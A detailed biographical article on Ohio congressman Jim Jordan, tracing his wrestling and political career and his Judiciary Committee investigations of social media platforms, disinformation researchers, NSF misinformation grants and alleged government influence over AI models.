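# Jim Jordan: Ohio congressman, House Judiciary Committee chair and investigator of AI companies

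## From wrestling coach to Judiciary Committee chair, 1987 to 2023

Jim Jordan (born 1964) is a Republican politician who has represented Ohio's 4th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2007. He became chair of the House Judiciary Committee in January 2023 and still holds the post as of December 2026. As chair, he has investigated social media companies, and later AI companies, over the speech their products allow. On 10 November 2026, House Republicans chose him as their next leader over Steve Scalise of Louisiana by 106 votes to 73 (Greene, 2026, *House Republicans Select Jim Jordan as Their New Leader*). Democrats won the House in that month's elections, so Jordan will become minority leader when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027.

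Jordan spent much of his first decade in Washington fighting the leaders of his own party. He built his standing far more through investigations and procedural fights than through legislation.

### Wrestling, coaching and Ohio politics

Jordan grew up in Champaign County, in western Ohio, and won four state high school wrestling titles with a record of 150 wins and one loss. At the University of Wisconsin he won the national college (NCAA) championship at 134 pounds in 1985 and 1986. In the 1985 final he beat John Smith, who went on to win six world and Olympic titles, according to the National Wrestling Hall of Fame's *Jim Jordan*. Smith beat him in the semifinal of the 1988 Olympic trials, and Jordan did not make the team. By then he was an assistant wrestling coach at Ohio State University, a job he held from 1987 to 1995 (1986 to 1994 according to the Hall of Fame).

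Jordan's years at Ohio State became a political issue in 2018, when former students came forward about Richard Strauss, the wrestling team's doctor. Trombino and Funk (2019), in *Report of the Independent Investigation*, found that Strauss had sexually abused at least 177 male students while the university employed him, and that staff knew of complaints as early as 1979 and failed to act on them. No wrestler has accused Jordan of abuse, but some have accused him of knowing about it and doing nothing. Three wrestlers said he must have known because the team discussed it in the locker room, NBC Boston reported, and the former athletic director Andy Geiger testified that Jordan "probably knew", according to Latin Times. Jordan has consistently denied it, and a spokesperson said he "never saw or heard of any abuse". The head coach, Russ Hellickson, said Jordan may not have known, and the former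 wrestler Mark Coleman withdrew comments that Jordan knew, saying he had no direct knowledge either way, as WOSU's *Former Ohio State Wrestler Backs Off Comments* (2018) records. Jordan answered questions under oath in July 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, but the transcript was still under seal in June 2026, so the public evidence of what Jordan knew is mostly other people's recollections and inferences. The federal lawsuits are against the university, over its failure to stop Strauss. In June 2026 its trustees approved a preliminary settlement of roughly $100 million with 279 of the 280 remaining plaintiffs, after earlier settlements of more than $61 million with 317 others, according to Claims Journal's *Ohio State OKs $100M Settlement With Hundreds of Former Students* (2026). Ferenchik (2026), in *Ohio State University may be on the hook for more payouts*, reported in October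 that a mediator can still decide whether the university owes the earlier group more.

Jordan left coaching for the Ohio House of Representatives, where he took his seat in January 1995 and served three terms. In 2000 he won a seat in the Ohio Senate with 88 percent of the vote to 12 percent for Jack Kaffenberger, an independent, and four years later he beat Kaffenberger again with 79 percent. He finished a law degree at Capital University in Columbus in 2001, his first year as a state senator. Voteview's *JORDAN, Jim (1964-)* reproduces an official congressional biography that lists him as a "lawyer, private practice", but Jordan said in 2018 that he never took the bar examination.

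Jordan ran for Congress in 2006, when Mike Oxley retired after 26 years representing the 4th district. He won the Republican primary and then beat the Democrat, Rick Siferd, with 60 percent of the vote. His share rose to 65 percent in 2008 and 71 percent in 2010, and he has won every election since. The district is mostly rural and safely Republican, so he has little to fear from a general election and party leaders have little to threaten him with.

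### The Republican Study Committee and the Freedom Caucus

Jordan's first platform in Washington was the Republican Study Committee. Despite its name, it is a caucus, not a House committee, so it cannot hold up bills or summon witnesses. Its members draft conservative alternatives to the leadership's proposals, especially a yearly budget, and press colleagues to vote for them. Jordan had done similar work before he led the group. *The Chairman*, his official biography from the House Judiciary Committee, credits him with the only balanced-budget alternative to President Obama's budget in 2009. He chaired the group in 2011 and 2012, the first two years of a new Republican majority under Speaker John Boehner, and turned down a seat on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills. Scalise, his later rival, succeeded him as chair.

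In 2013 the group's conservatives pushed hardest for a plan to withhold government funding until Democrats accepted changes to the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. The government shut down for 16 days and reopened with the law essentially intact. Jordan was no longer chair, but *Rolling Stone* described him as the group's most powerful member.

The Study Committee's size limited the pressure it could apply, because most House Republicans belonged to it, including many who would not vote against the Speaker. In January 2015 Jordan and eight colleagues founded a smaller group, the House Freedom Caucus, and Jordan became its first chair. Members joined by invitation, and the group's rules bound them all to any position that four-fifths supported, with limited exceptions.

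The rule mattered because Republicans then held 247 of the 435 seats, and a bill needs 218 votes if every member is present. When Democrats voted together against a bill, 30 Republican defectors could defeat it, and the Freedom Caucus had somewhat more members than that. Boehner could rewrite the bill to suit them or find the missing votes among Democrats, which lost him support in his own party each time. Voting together therefore gave a few dozen members more influence over the Speaker than a much larger group that complained but voted yes.

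The same arithmetic applied to the Speaker's job, since the whole House elects the Speaker and can remove one. In July 2015 Mark Meadows of North Carolina, another founder of the caucus, filed a motion to declare the office vacant. If the House had voted on it, Boehner might have needed Democratic votes to survive. He announced his resignation in September. Accounts usually credit the Freedom Caucus with forcing him out. But the House never voted on the motion, and Boehner said he had already meant to leave at the end of that year, so it is safer to say that the caucus made it harder for him to stay and hastened his departure.

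### From internal critic to Trump ally

Donald Trump's election changed whom Jordan was fighting, though not immediately. In March 2017 Jordan dismissed the Republican leadership's replacement for the Affordable Care Act as "Obamacare Lite", but in May he voted for a revised version. By the end of that year his main target was the Justice Department investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, led by special counsel Robert Mueller.

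Jordan questioned Mueller's impartiality and asked Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general who supervised the inquiry, either to disband it or to appoint a second special counsel to investigate Mueller. Rosenstein refused, saying no credible allegation of a crime justified a second appointment. In June 2018 Jordan and Meadows filed a resolution giving the Justice Department seven days to hand over documents about Mueller's appointment and the FBI's decisions in 2016. In July they introduced articles of impeachment against Rosenstein, accusing him of withholding material from Congress. They said they were defending Congress's right to information from the executive branch. Congress does have that right, and Jordan would invoke it for years afterwards, but these documents concerned an investigation of the president he supported.

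That summer he also made his first serious bid to lead the party, announcing in July 2018 that he would run for speaker to succeed Paul Ryan, who was retiring. Democrats then won the House, which left Republicans choosing a minority leader, and Kevin McCarthy of California beat Jordan by 159 votes to 43. Judging by that vote, Jordan's loyal following was only a little larger than the Freedom Caucus.

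McCarthy still gave Jordan prominent roles. In January 2019 Jordan became ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, on the House Oversight Committee. When Democrats opened an impeachment inquiry that autumn into Trump's dealings with Ukraine, Jordan was among its loudest opponents. On 23 October he and about two dozen other Republicans delayed the Intelligence Committee's questioning of a Pentagon official by occupying the area outside the secure room where it was about to begin. Jordan said members were protesting against a partisan process conducted in secret. Some of the protesters, though, sat on committees whose members could already attend and ask questions. Republican leaders then gave Jordan a temporary seat on the Intelligence Committee for the public hearings, and in March 2020 he became ranking member of the Judiciary Committee.

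Jordan's support for Trump went furthest after the 2020 election. In December 2020 he and 125 other House Republicans signed a brief backing *Texas v. Pennsylvania*, in which Texas asked the Supreme Court to set aside the results in states Joe Biden had won. The court declined to hear the case because Texas lacked standing to challenge another state's election. Jordan said that month that nobody could convince him Trump had lost, and on 5 January 2021 he alleged fraud. A week later he said, "I've never said that this election was stolen". That is difficult to reconcile with his earlier statements, including his accusation in October 2020 that Democrats were "trying to steal the election".

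Before Congress met on 6 January to certify the result, Jordan also sent Meadows, by then Trump's chief of staff, a text arguing that Vice President Mike Pence should refuse to count electoral votes he believed were unconstitutional. Jordan later confirmed sending it and said he was forwarding a lawyer's argument. He was one of 139 House Republicans who voted to reject electoral votes after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. He later called the attack "as wrong as wrong can be". Trump awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom on 11 January.

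### The speakership ballots of 2023

Republicans won back the House in November 2022 with 222 seats, a majority so thin that a handful of members could block a Speaker. Jordan had helped to develop that tactic, but in January 2023 he opposed its use and nominated McCarthy for Speaker on the second ballot. Matt Gaetz of Florida then nominated Jordan. Nineteen Republicans voted for Jordan against his wishes, enough to deny McCarthy a majority, and twenty did so on the next ballot. McCarthy won on the fifteenth.

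The House removed Kevin McCarthy as Speaker on 3 October 2023, nine months after electing him. Jordan, endorsed by Trump, ran to replace him. Steve Scalise beat Jordan for the party's nomination but withdrew a day later because too few Republicans would support him on the floor. Jordan then won the nomination against Austin Scott of Georgia. He needed 217 votes on the floor and could lose only four of the 221 Republicans, but he received 200 votes on the first ballot, 199 on the second and 194 on the third.

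The holdouts included senior members of the Appropriations Committee and Republicans from districts that Biden had carried, and both groups had reason to dislike shutdown politics. They did to Jordan what the Freedom Caucus had done to Boehner. Jordan lost votes with each round of pressure on them, and after the third ballot his colleagues dropped him as nominee by secret vote. *House Republicans Elect Jim Jordan to Lead Their Fight in Next Congress* (Rosenberg, 2026) counts two failed bids to lead the party before the successful one. *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses* (Parry and Castro, 2026) notes that the 2026 result reversed the contest with Scalise. A minority leader needs only a majority of the party's own members, so a floor revolt like the one in 2023 could not stop him this time.

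### What the chair of a committee can do

After losing his bid for Speaker in October 2023, Jordan remained chair of the Judiciary Committee, a post he had held since January. It may have been more useful for his purposes than the speakership. He has never been much of a legislator. As of 2023, after more than 16 years in the House, he had not sponsored a bill that became law. That record doesn't cover bills he has sponsored since, though people often repeat it as if it were current. It is also a crude measure, because leaders often fold one member's text into another member's bill, and some measures cannot become law. In May 2014, for instance, the House passed Jordan's nonbinding resolution calling on the attorney general to appoint a special counsel over the Internal Revenue Service's treatment of conservative groups. The attorney general did not act on it.

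A chair can accomplish a lot without passing legislation. The chair schedules the committee's hearings, chooses their subjects and most of the witnesses, and directs the majority's investigators. House rules let a committee delegate its subpoena power to the chair, and the Judiciary chair can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, without a vote. A ranking member has none of these powers. He can question witnesses, invite a few of his own, and write to companies or agencies to ask for their cooperation, but they can refuse. He can also publish reports, but only from material that someone has volunteered or the majority has shared.

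If someone refuses a congressional subpoena, the committee can recommend a contempt citation, but the full House has to approve it, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The House committee investigating the Capitol attack subpoenaed Jordan himself in May 2022. He did not testify, and the committee only referred him to the House Ethics Committee. A company with business before Congress has more reason to comply than a sitting congressman did.

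Jordan's inquiries as chair usually moved from requests for documents to a subpoena and then a report. In one of the first, begun in February 2023, he investigated a memo from the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia, that described "radical traditionalist Catholics" as potential violent extremists. The bureau answered his requests with 18 heavily redacted pages. In April Jordan subpoenaed its director, Christopher Wray, and in December the committee released a report alleging that the memo's reach went beyond the Richmond office, contrary to Wray's testimony. Many of the committee's publications under Jordan are interim staff reports, which the majority's staff write to make the majority's case and which are not findings of the whole committee. They can contain documents that outsiders would not otherwise have seen, but the same staff select them. Jordan applied the same methods to technology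 companies, partly through the Weaponization Subcommittee, a Judiciary panel on alleged abuses of federal power that he also chaired.

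## How content moderation became Jordan's main issue, 2020 to 2024

When Jordan became the Judiciary Committee's ranking member in March 2020, its antitrust subcommittee was already investigating whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had too much power over their markets. Jordan was more interested in content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions to remove, label, demote or allow users' posts. When the four companies' chief executives testified that July, he accused them in his opening statement of being "out to get conservatives". "That's not a hunch, that's not a suspicion, that's a fact," he said, according to The Hill's *Jordan confronts tech CEOs over claims of anti-conservative bias*. He then listed cases in which platforms had removed or restricted conservative material, including false claims about COVID-19.

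A list like that can't establish bias unless someone compares it with how the platforms treated similar posts from the left. David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called the problem nonexistent and cited studies that had found no discrimination, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Not an actual problem': Top Democrat dismisses conservative censorship complaints*. The platforms also denied discriminating. Conservative pages were often among the most viewed on Facebook, but a page can draw a huge audience and still lose posts unfairly. The companies' internal records might have helped settle the question, but Jordan was in the minority and could not compel the companies to produce them.

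### Antitrust without new powers for regulators

In October 2020 the committee's Democrats published a long report calling for tougher antitrust law. Jordan released an alternative that focused on alleged bias. Ken Buck of Colorado, his ally in the Freedom Caucus, wrote another that put antitrust first.

Buck and Cicilline then worked on five bills, which they introduced with colleagues from both parties in June 2021. The bills would have restricted acquisitions by the largest platforms, made it easier for users to move their data, stopped platforms from favoring their own products, and given the antitrust agencies more money. Jordan opposed the package. In The Federalist's *Divergence Between Reps. Jim Jordan, Ken Buck Illustrates Conservative Divide On Tech* (2021), he objected that it gave power to the Federal Trade Commission, whose new chair, Lina Khan, he called "radically left", but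 gave no remedy to people whose posts the platforms had removed. He and Mark Meadows argued in a Fox News op-ed that companies needing regulators' permission to make acquisitions would try to please the Biden administration by acting against conservatives. Buck answered that monopoly caused the censorship, because users had nowhere else to go.

Jordan and Meadows ended their op-ed by proposing to break the companies up. The following month, *House Judiciary Republicans Release Agenda for Taking on Big Tech* (2021) proposed doing so under existing antitrust law, with faster trials and direct appeals to the Supreme Court. Jordan's side also wanted to move all antitrust enforcement to the Justice Department and let users sue platforms for censorship. He objected to giving regulators new powers, but this distinction made little practical difference to the companies because none of them had yet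 been broken up under existing law.

The plan to let users sue is also hard to reconcile with Jordan's later arguments. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and over moderation. Republicans wanted to narrow it to require "objectively reasonable criteria" for removing posts. Judges would then have decided which of a platform's rules were reasonable, which is itself a form of government control over speech.

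After Republicans took the House in January 2023, Buck was an obvious candidate to chair the antitrust subcommittee because he had been its top Republican. Jordan chose Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who had not served on the subcommittee and had voted against tighter antitrust enforcement. Buck told Fox News that Jordan had "made a decision on what direction he wanted the committee to go". Jordan's spokesman, Russell Dye, said no options had been ruled out. May (2023), in *US House leadership shuffle lowers temperature on antitrust focus*, interpreted the choice as a shift from policing corporate power to reining in the federal government, and Jordan's record over the next two years supports that interpretation.

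From 2023 Jordan directed his main complaint at government officials, which gave him a better legal argument. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a platform does not violate it by removing conservative posts on its own initiative, but an official who forces the platform to remove them may violate the user's rights. Jordan treated the companies partly as the officials' accomplices and partly as their victims.

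### The Weaponization Subcommittee

The House created the Weaponization Subcommittee on 10 January 2023 by 221 votes to 211. Kevin McCarthy had promised it to members of the Freedom Caucus while seeking their votes for Speaker. Its mandate was to examine how federal agencies investigate and collect information about American citizens, including information the agencies get from private companies or share with those companies. This was broad enough to cover the FBI, school board protests and social media. The subcommittee could issue subpoenas, examine open criminal investigations, and access the sensitive material available to the House Intelligence Committee.

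Jordan chaired the subcommittee alongside the full committee. It had 12 seats for Republicans and nine for Democrats. Stacey Plaskett, the delegate from the US Virgin Islands, was the ranking member. One of the Republicans, Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, was a lawyer who had worked for the New Civil Liberties Alliance, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). That group represented plaintiffs in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit that made much the same allegations as Jordan.

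Republicans compared the panel to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies in the 1970s. Jerry Nadler, then the Judiciary Committee's ranking member, replied that the Church Committee had been bipartisan and had relied on verifiable evidence, while this one was "fueled by conspiracy theories". The subcommittee ended with that Congress on 3 January 2025. By then its staff had published a series of reports, two of them on AI, and a final one of 17,019 pages, mostly interview and deposition transcripts. Jordan continued the social media investigation through the full committee.

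### Letters, subpoenas, interviews and reports

Jordan first wrote to the large technology companies about their effect on free speech in December 2022, weeks before he gained subpoena power. In February 2023 he subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for information about their moderation and their contacts with the government. That July he scheduled a committee vote on holding Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in contempt, but called it off after Meta handed over more internal documents. Some of the most useful evidence in the investigation came from Meta's files.

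Federal agencies gave Jordan far less. On 18 April 2023, he asked the FBI and the Justice Department for their communications with platforms. Four months later they had produced only one document, a publicly available transcript of an FBI agent's deposition in *Missouri v. Biden*, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas FBI and DOJ in Censorship Investigation* (2023). Jordan subpoenaed both agencies on 17 August.

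The committee also interviewed company employees behind closed doors. Staff from both parties could ask questions, and a false answer could be a federal crime. Dye told The New Republic that Jordan had issued more than 20 subpoenas and interviewed more than 20 current and former employees. Jordan's staff used the interviews and documents in interim reports, and he held hearings to publicize the allegations. In March 2023 the subcommittee heard from Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, two of the journalists who had published the Twitter Files, internal records that Elon Musk had opened to them after buying the company. Until the final report came out in December 2024, outsiders mostly had to judge the interviews from excerpts that one party or the other had chosen.

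### The coercion claim and the evidence for it

The committee described its subject as "collusion and coercion between the federal government and Big Tech companies". It claimed that Biden administration officials got platforms to suppress lawful speech, sometimes by threatening them (coercion) and sometimes by working with companies that were willing (collusion). Officials are free to tell a platform that a post is false and ask it to act. Jawboning, or informal government pressure on a private company to restrict or change speech, ranges from that kind of persuasion to outright threats, and most of the evidence falls between the two.

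Nobody seriously disputes that officials applied pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) quotes messages from 2021, when the White House was pressing Facebook to act against vaccine misinformation. After Facebook left up a particular post, the White House's director of digital strategy complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another official wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople also publicly raised the possibility of changes to antitrust law and Section 230. Neither message named a penalty, but a company whose business depended on Section 230 could reasonably have taken the messages and public statements together as a threat.

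Documents that Jordan's committee obtained suggest that some of the pressure worked. In March 2021 an Amazon employee attributed changes in the company's bookstore policies to "criticism from the Biden people". In July 2021 Nick Clegg, a senior Facebook executive, asked why the company had removed claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. A colleague answered that the company had been "under pressure from the [Biden] administration and others to do more" and shouldn't have done it. These remarks are better evidence than later company statements because employees made them to each other at the time. But since the colleague also mentioned "others", it is unclear how much the White House contributed.

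Meta (2024) gave its official account in a letter to Jordan that Zuckerberg signed on 26 August 2024. He wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" to censor COVID-19 posts, including some jokes and satire. He said the pressure was wrong and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it. He also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", but acknowledged that Meta had changed its enforcement "in the wake of this pressure". He did not say outright that the pressure caused the change, and he did not describe any threat.

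In the same letter, Zuckerberg said Facebook should not have demoted a *New York Post* story about the Biden family before the 2020 election. The FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian disinformation operation. Zuckerberg did not say the FBI had asked Facebook to demote the story, and Trump was president at the time.

Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, followed with a letter on 23 September 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Its lawyer wrote that Biden officials had "pressed the Company" about COVID-19 posts that "did not violate its policies", and called such attempts to dictate moderation "unacceptable and wrong" (quoted in Caldwell, 2025, *'UNACCEPTABLE': Google Blasts Biden Admin Speech Policies*). The company also promised to let creators return to YouTube if it had banned them under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. Jordan treated the letter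 as vindication. But the lawyer also wrote that Alphabet had "consistently fought against those efforts", which is hard to reconcile with WORLD's headline, *YouTube complied with U.S. censors during COVID, Google says*.

Jamie Raskin, who had succeeded Nadler as ranking member, thought the letter read "like a coerced confession". Raskin (2025) wrote to YouTube's chief executive that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees and that none had testified to coercion or undue pressure. When asked whether YouTube had changed its vaccine policy in 2021 because of the administration, an executive in its trust and safety unit did not recall that happening. YouTube had first extended its COVID-19 rules to vaccine claims in October 2020, under Trump. Raskin also noted that within days of sending its letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account.

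The timing of Alphabet's letter is a good reason to discount its tone, but not to conclude that its facts are false. Raskin chose which testimony to quote, and several of the answers were versions of "not that I can recall", which is weaker than a denial. The letter and the testimony can both be true if officials pressed YouTube repeatedly and its staff did not feel forced to act. That would support a charge of jawboning but not of coercion.

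### Murthy v. Missouri and its settlement

The courts did not settle the question. Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five social media users joined them that August. In July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the administration from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms. Jordan and 11 other House Republicans filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) responded with a letter reminding him that courts in that circuit punish lawyers who misrepresent facts.

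On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can fix. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they could not rely on past removals alone. They had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of a particular official's actions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had not shown this, partly because officials' intense contacts with the platforms in 2021 had largely subsided by 2022.

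Barrett did look closely at causation, and her findings are awkward for Jordan. Platforms had been removing similar posts before the officials got involved, and Facebook had announced a broader COVID-19 policy in February 2021, before the White House began contacting it. The companies also rejected some requests, saying the posts broke no rules. Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". For example, he had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the record showed the company telling an official how to report an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

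But Barrett accepted that officials had "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices", and the majority said it was not deciding whether any official had broken the law. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, would have decided that question and ruled for at least one plaintiff. The decision therefore weakens the idea that the government was behind platform moderation generally, but leaves open whether officials coerced a platform in a particular case.

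The case went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing. The federal government, which was the defendant, moved to the plaintiffs' side after Trump returned to office. On his first day back, he signed an executive order declaring that the Biden administration had "trampled free speech rights", and two of the plaintiffs later took jobs in his administration. The parties settled on 23 March 2026. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress posts. The ban lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. It does not apply to the White House or the FBI, which the appeals court had found most at fault. Officials may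 still tell a platform that a post is wrong. The parties agreed that the settlement was not an admission on any issue of fact or law.

Supporters of the lawsuit nevertheless presented the decree as proof of a censorship regime. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, objected that no court had found one and that the government "wanted to lose". Renée DiResta was research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the groups Jordan investigated, so she is not a neutral observer, but the text of the decree supports her on this point.

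### The disinformation researchers

Jordan's investigation of researchers centered on the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false and misleading claims about voting in 2020 and reported some of them to the platforms. The Stanford group ran it with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the research company Graphika and a lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Jordan asked the universities for documents in March 2023 and subpoenaed Stanford the next month. In an interim report published that November, his staff called the researchers "pseudo-experts" and accused the government of using them to censor Americans indirectly.

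The accusation depends on the partnership's relationship with CISA. The staff's best evidence was a July 2020 email in which an Atlantic Council employee wrote that the group had set up the partnership at the agency's request. The Stanford researchers said the idea came from students who had interned at CISA, and that the agency did not control their work. Separately, CISA sent platforms election officials' reports of false posts until 2022, usually with a note that it would not penalize a company for ignoring them.

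The email makes it difficult to describe the project as wholly independent of the government, but it does not show that the researchers could make a platform do anything. According to the partnership, platforms acted on about 35 percent of the links it reported, labeling posts more often than removing them.

The researchers said they spent months collecting documents and preparing for interviews, and that some of them, including students, received threats. Stanford reportedly spent millions of dollars on lawyers, though part of that went on private lawsuits, including one brought by two of the *Missouri v. Biden* plaintiffs. The researchers also argued that Jordan was using government power to discourage speech he disliked, just as he accused the White House of doing. The committee replied that the researchers had worked with federal agencies to get other people's posts taken down, and that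 Congress was entitled to examine the arrangement. Congress does have that authority, but even a lawful subpoena can deter a university from continuing a research program.

In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract lapse and the Observatory stopped its election work. Jordan's committee celebrated this as a victory for free speech. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group because of outside pressure and said the group's founding grants were running out. It also complained that congressional investigations and lawsuits were chilling legitimate research. The University of Washington's center continued to study election rumors.

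## The inquiry extends to artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2025

Jordan came to AI through content moderation. Platforms already used software to find posts that broke their rules, and in early 2024 his staff objected that the federal government was paying universities to build better software for this. Later that year they worried that officials could suppress an opinion by pressing a chatbot's developer to train the model not to express it. Because a chatbot writes its own text, the officials would not need a platform to delete anybody's post.

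### The National Science Foundation grants

On 6 February 2024 the Weaponization Subcommittee published an interim staff report called *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. The foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research outside medicine. Jordan's staff focused on Track F, a program that paid for research into "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". Teams received $750,000 to develop an idea, and those NSF chose for a second phase received another $5 million.

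WiseDex, at the University of Michigan, combined AI with the pooled judgments of ordinary people to help platforms flag more posts as harmful misinformation. Course Correct, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, aimed to help journalists find and counter false claims. It began with subjects such as vaccines and had since moved to food safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). Search Lit, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a set of tools for teaching people to recognize misinformation. A fourth grant went to Meedan, a technology nonprofit that works with fact-checkers.

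The staff called all of this the development of "censorship and propaganda tools". The label fits WiseDex best. In notes from the Michigan team's first pitch to NSF, which Jordan read aloud that day, the researchers offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Their own use of the word "censorship" is hard to explain away. But platforms would still have decided what to do with flagged posts, and WiseDex never got its second-phase funding. The label fits Course Correct and Search Lit much less well, because corrections and lessons add speech and leave the original post up.

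Jordan also objected to how the researchers wrote about the public. The MIT-led team had proposed to help rural and indigenous communities, military veterans and older adults, whom it considered especially susceptible to misinformation. Jordan paraphrased this as "you're too stupid to know what's true", which is harsher than anything he quoted. He also read out a passage that does sound condescending in a grant proposal about misinformation. It described people who treat the Bible and the Constitution as sacred and consult primary sources "rather than rely on expert consensus".

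The staff also alleged a cover-up. After the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, reported on Track F in February 2023 and linked to NSF's videos about it, a program manager wrote that he would see about pulling the videos down "or locking the page ASAP". NSF staff also drew up a media strategy and considered a list of conservative outlets to avoid. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Emails Show How Biden Officials Considered Covering Up Censorship Activities*, an NSF spokesperson denied any concealment and said that the strategy broke agency policy, that the agency's leaders had not known about it and that nobody was using it. The emails are decent evidence that some NSF employees wanted to avoid scrutiny, but they don't show that anyone was prevented from speaking.

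NSF told the Washington Examiner that it "does not engage in censorship" and had no role in platforms' content policies. It said Congress had directed it to study technologies such as deepfakes. Jordan subpoenaed the agency the same day for its internal records.

Mike Wagner, a Wisconsin professor who worked on Course Correct, had already received a letter from Jordan in August 2023 asking for documents, followed by a subpoena in September, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors*. Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over NSF, defended the grant recipients in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (Office of Valerie Foushee, 2024). They said that researchers, including students, had faced intimidation by the Judiciary Committee and death threats from online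 mobs.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group whose president Jordan had invited to testify, was a less predictable critic. It had warned in an earlier *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying 'misinformation'* that demanding academics' research records "raises serious red flags".

### The hearing of 6 February 2024

Jordan held a hearing on AI and censorship on the day the report came out. Stacey Plaskett, the ranking member, complained that it was the subcommittee's sixth hearing with the same title, and Democrats spent much of their time on what Trump might do in a second term. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, gave the most concrete account of the danger. He said the volume of posts had always been the main obstacle to moderating a large platform, and that AI could remove that obstacle and also block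 a subject before anyone posted about it.

Whether a research grant can violate the First Amendment is less clear. Darrell Issa of California asked Lee Fang, a journalist who had covered the Twitter Files and was testifying at the Republicans' invitation, about this. According to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), Fang said that "the potential is there" and that the government may not censor by proxy. Each time Issa pressed him further, Fang said the answer depended on evidence that someone had used the projects to censor Americans. Issa replied that "clearly there was", but gave no example.

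Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's president, moved the discussion from moderation software to chatbots. He testified that his staff had asked ChatGPT for a poem on why each member was the best politician in the country. He said it refused only for Republicans, including Jordan, and wrote generic verses for two others. Plaskett then produced a ChatGPT poem about Jordan, and Democrats put poems about eleven Republican members into the record. Lukianoff replied that he had screenshots, and that the program's answers varied but "consistently" favored one side.

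Both could be right, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. For the same reason, a handful of poems is weak evidence of a political lean. Measuring one would require repeating each prompt many times with the same wording and model version. Evidence of a lean would not by itself implicate the government. Lukianoff, who described himself as left of center, blamed people on his own side of politics for building their bias into the technology.

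In his prepared statement, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) called regulatory overreach "the most chilling threat". He warned that a panic over AI could let a few people decide which ideas and even which questions to permit, "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment'". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend.) He argued that strict rules would also favor existing companies, which can afford to comply, and leave fewer competing models to check an answer against. He expected this to produce a body of supposedly official facts that nobody could trust.

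This argument is much broader than the complaint about NSF. Almost any safety rule affects what a model will say, so almost any could be treated as a speech restriction. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, entered President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety and security, Executive Order 14110, into the hearing record, and Jordan's staff built a case against it over the following months.

### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

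Two weeks later, Google provided a far better example than the poems. Its Gemini model was producing images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers and American founders, and on 22 February Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range made no sense. In early March, Jordan asked Alphabet for records that might show whether the Biden administration had influenced Gemini. Google's explanation did not mention government officials, but the episode showed how a decision made during development can distort a model's answers for everyone who uses it.

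The subcommittee published *Censorship's Next Frontier* on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before it ceased to exist. Hageman, a subcommittee member, presented the report as the follow-up to the NSF report in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. Jordan's staff argued that the Biden administration had learned from social media and was trying to get control of AI while companies were still deciding how their models should behave. They said the administration was doing this by pressing developers to prevent bias and misinformation, paying for moderation research, and working with foreign governments on AI rules.

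They recommended that the government stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where those decisions concern "misinformation" or "bias". They wanted Congress to stop funding censorship-related research and to end cooperation with foreign bodies on AI rules that restrict lawful speech. They also urged Congress to avoid needless AI regulation, arguing that any regulator gains leverage over the companies it regulates.

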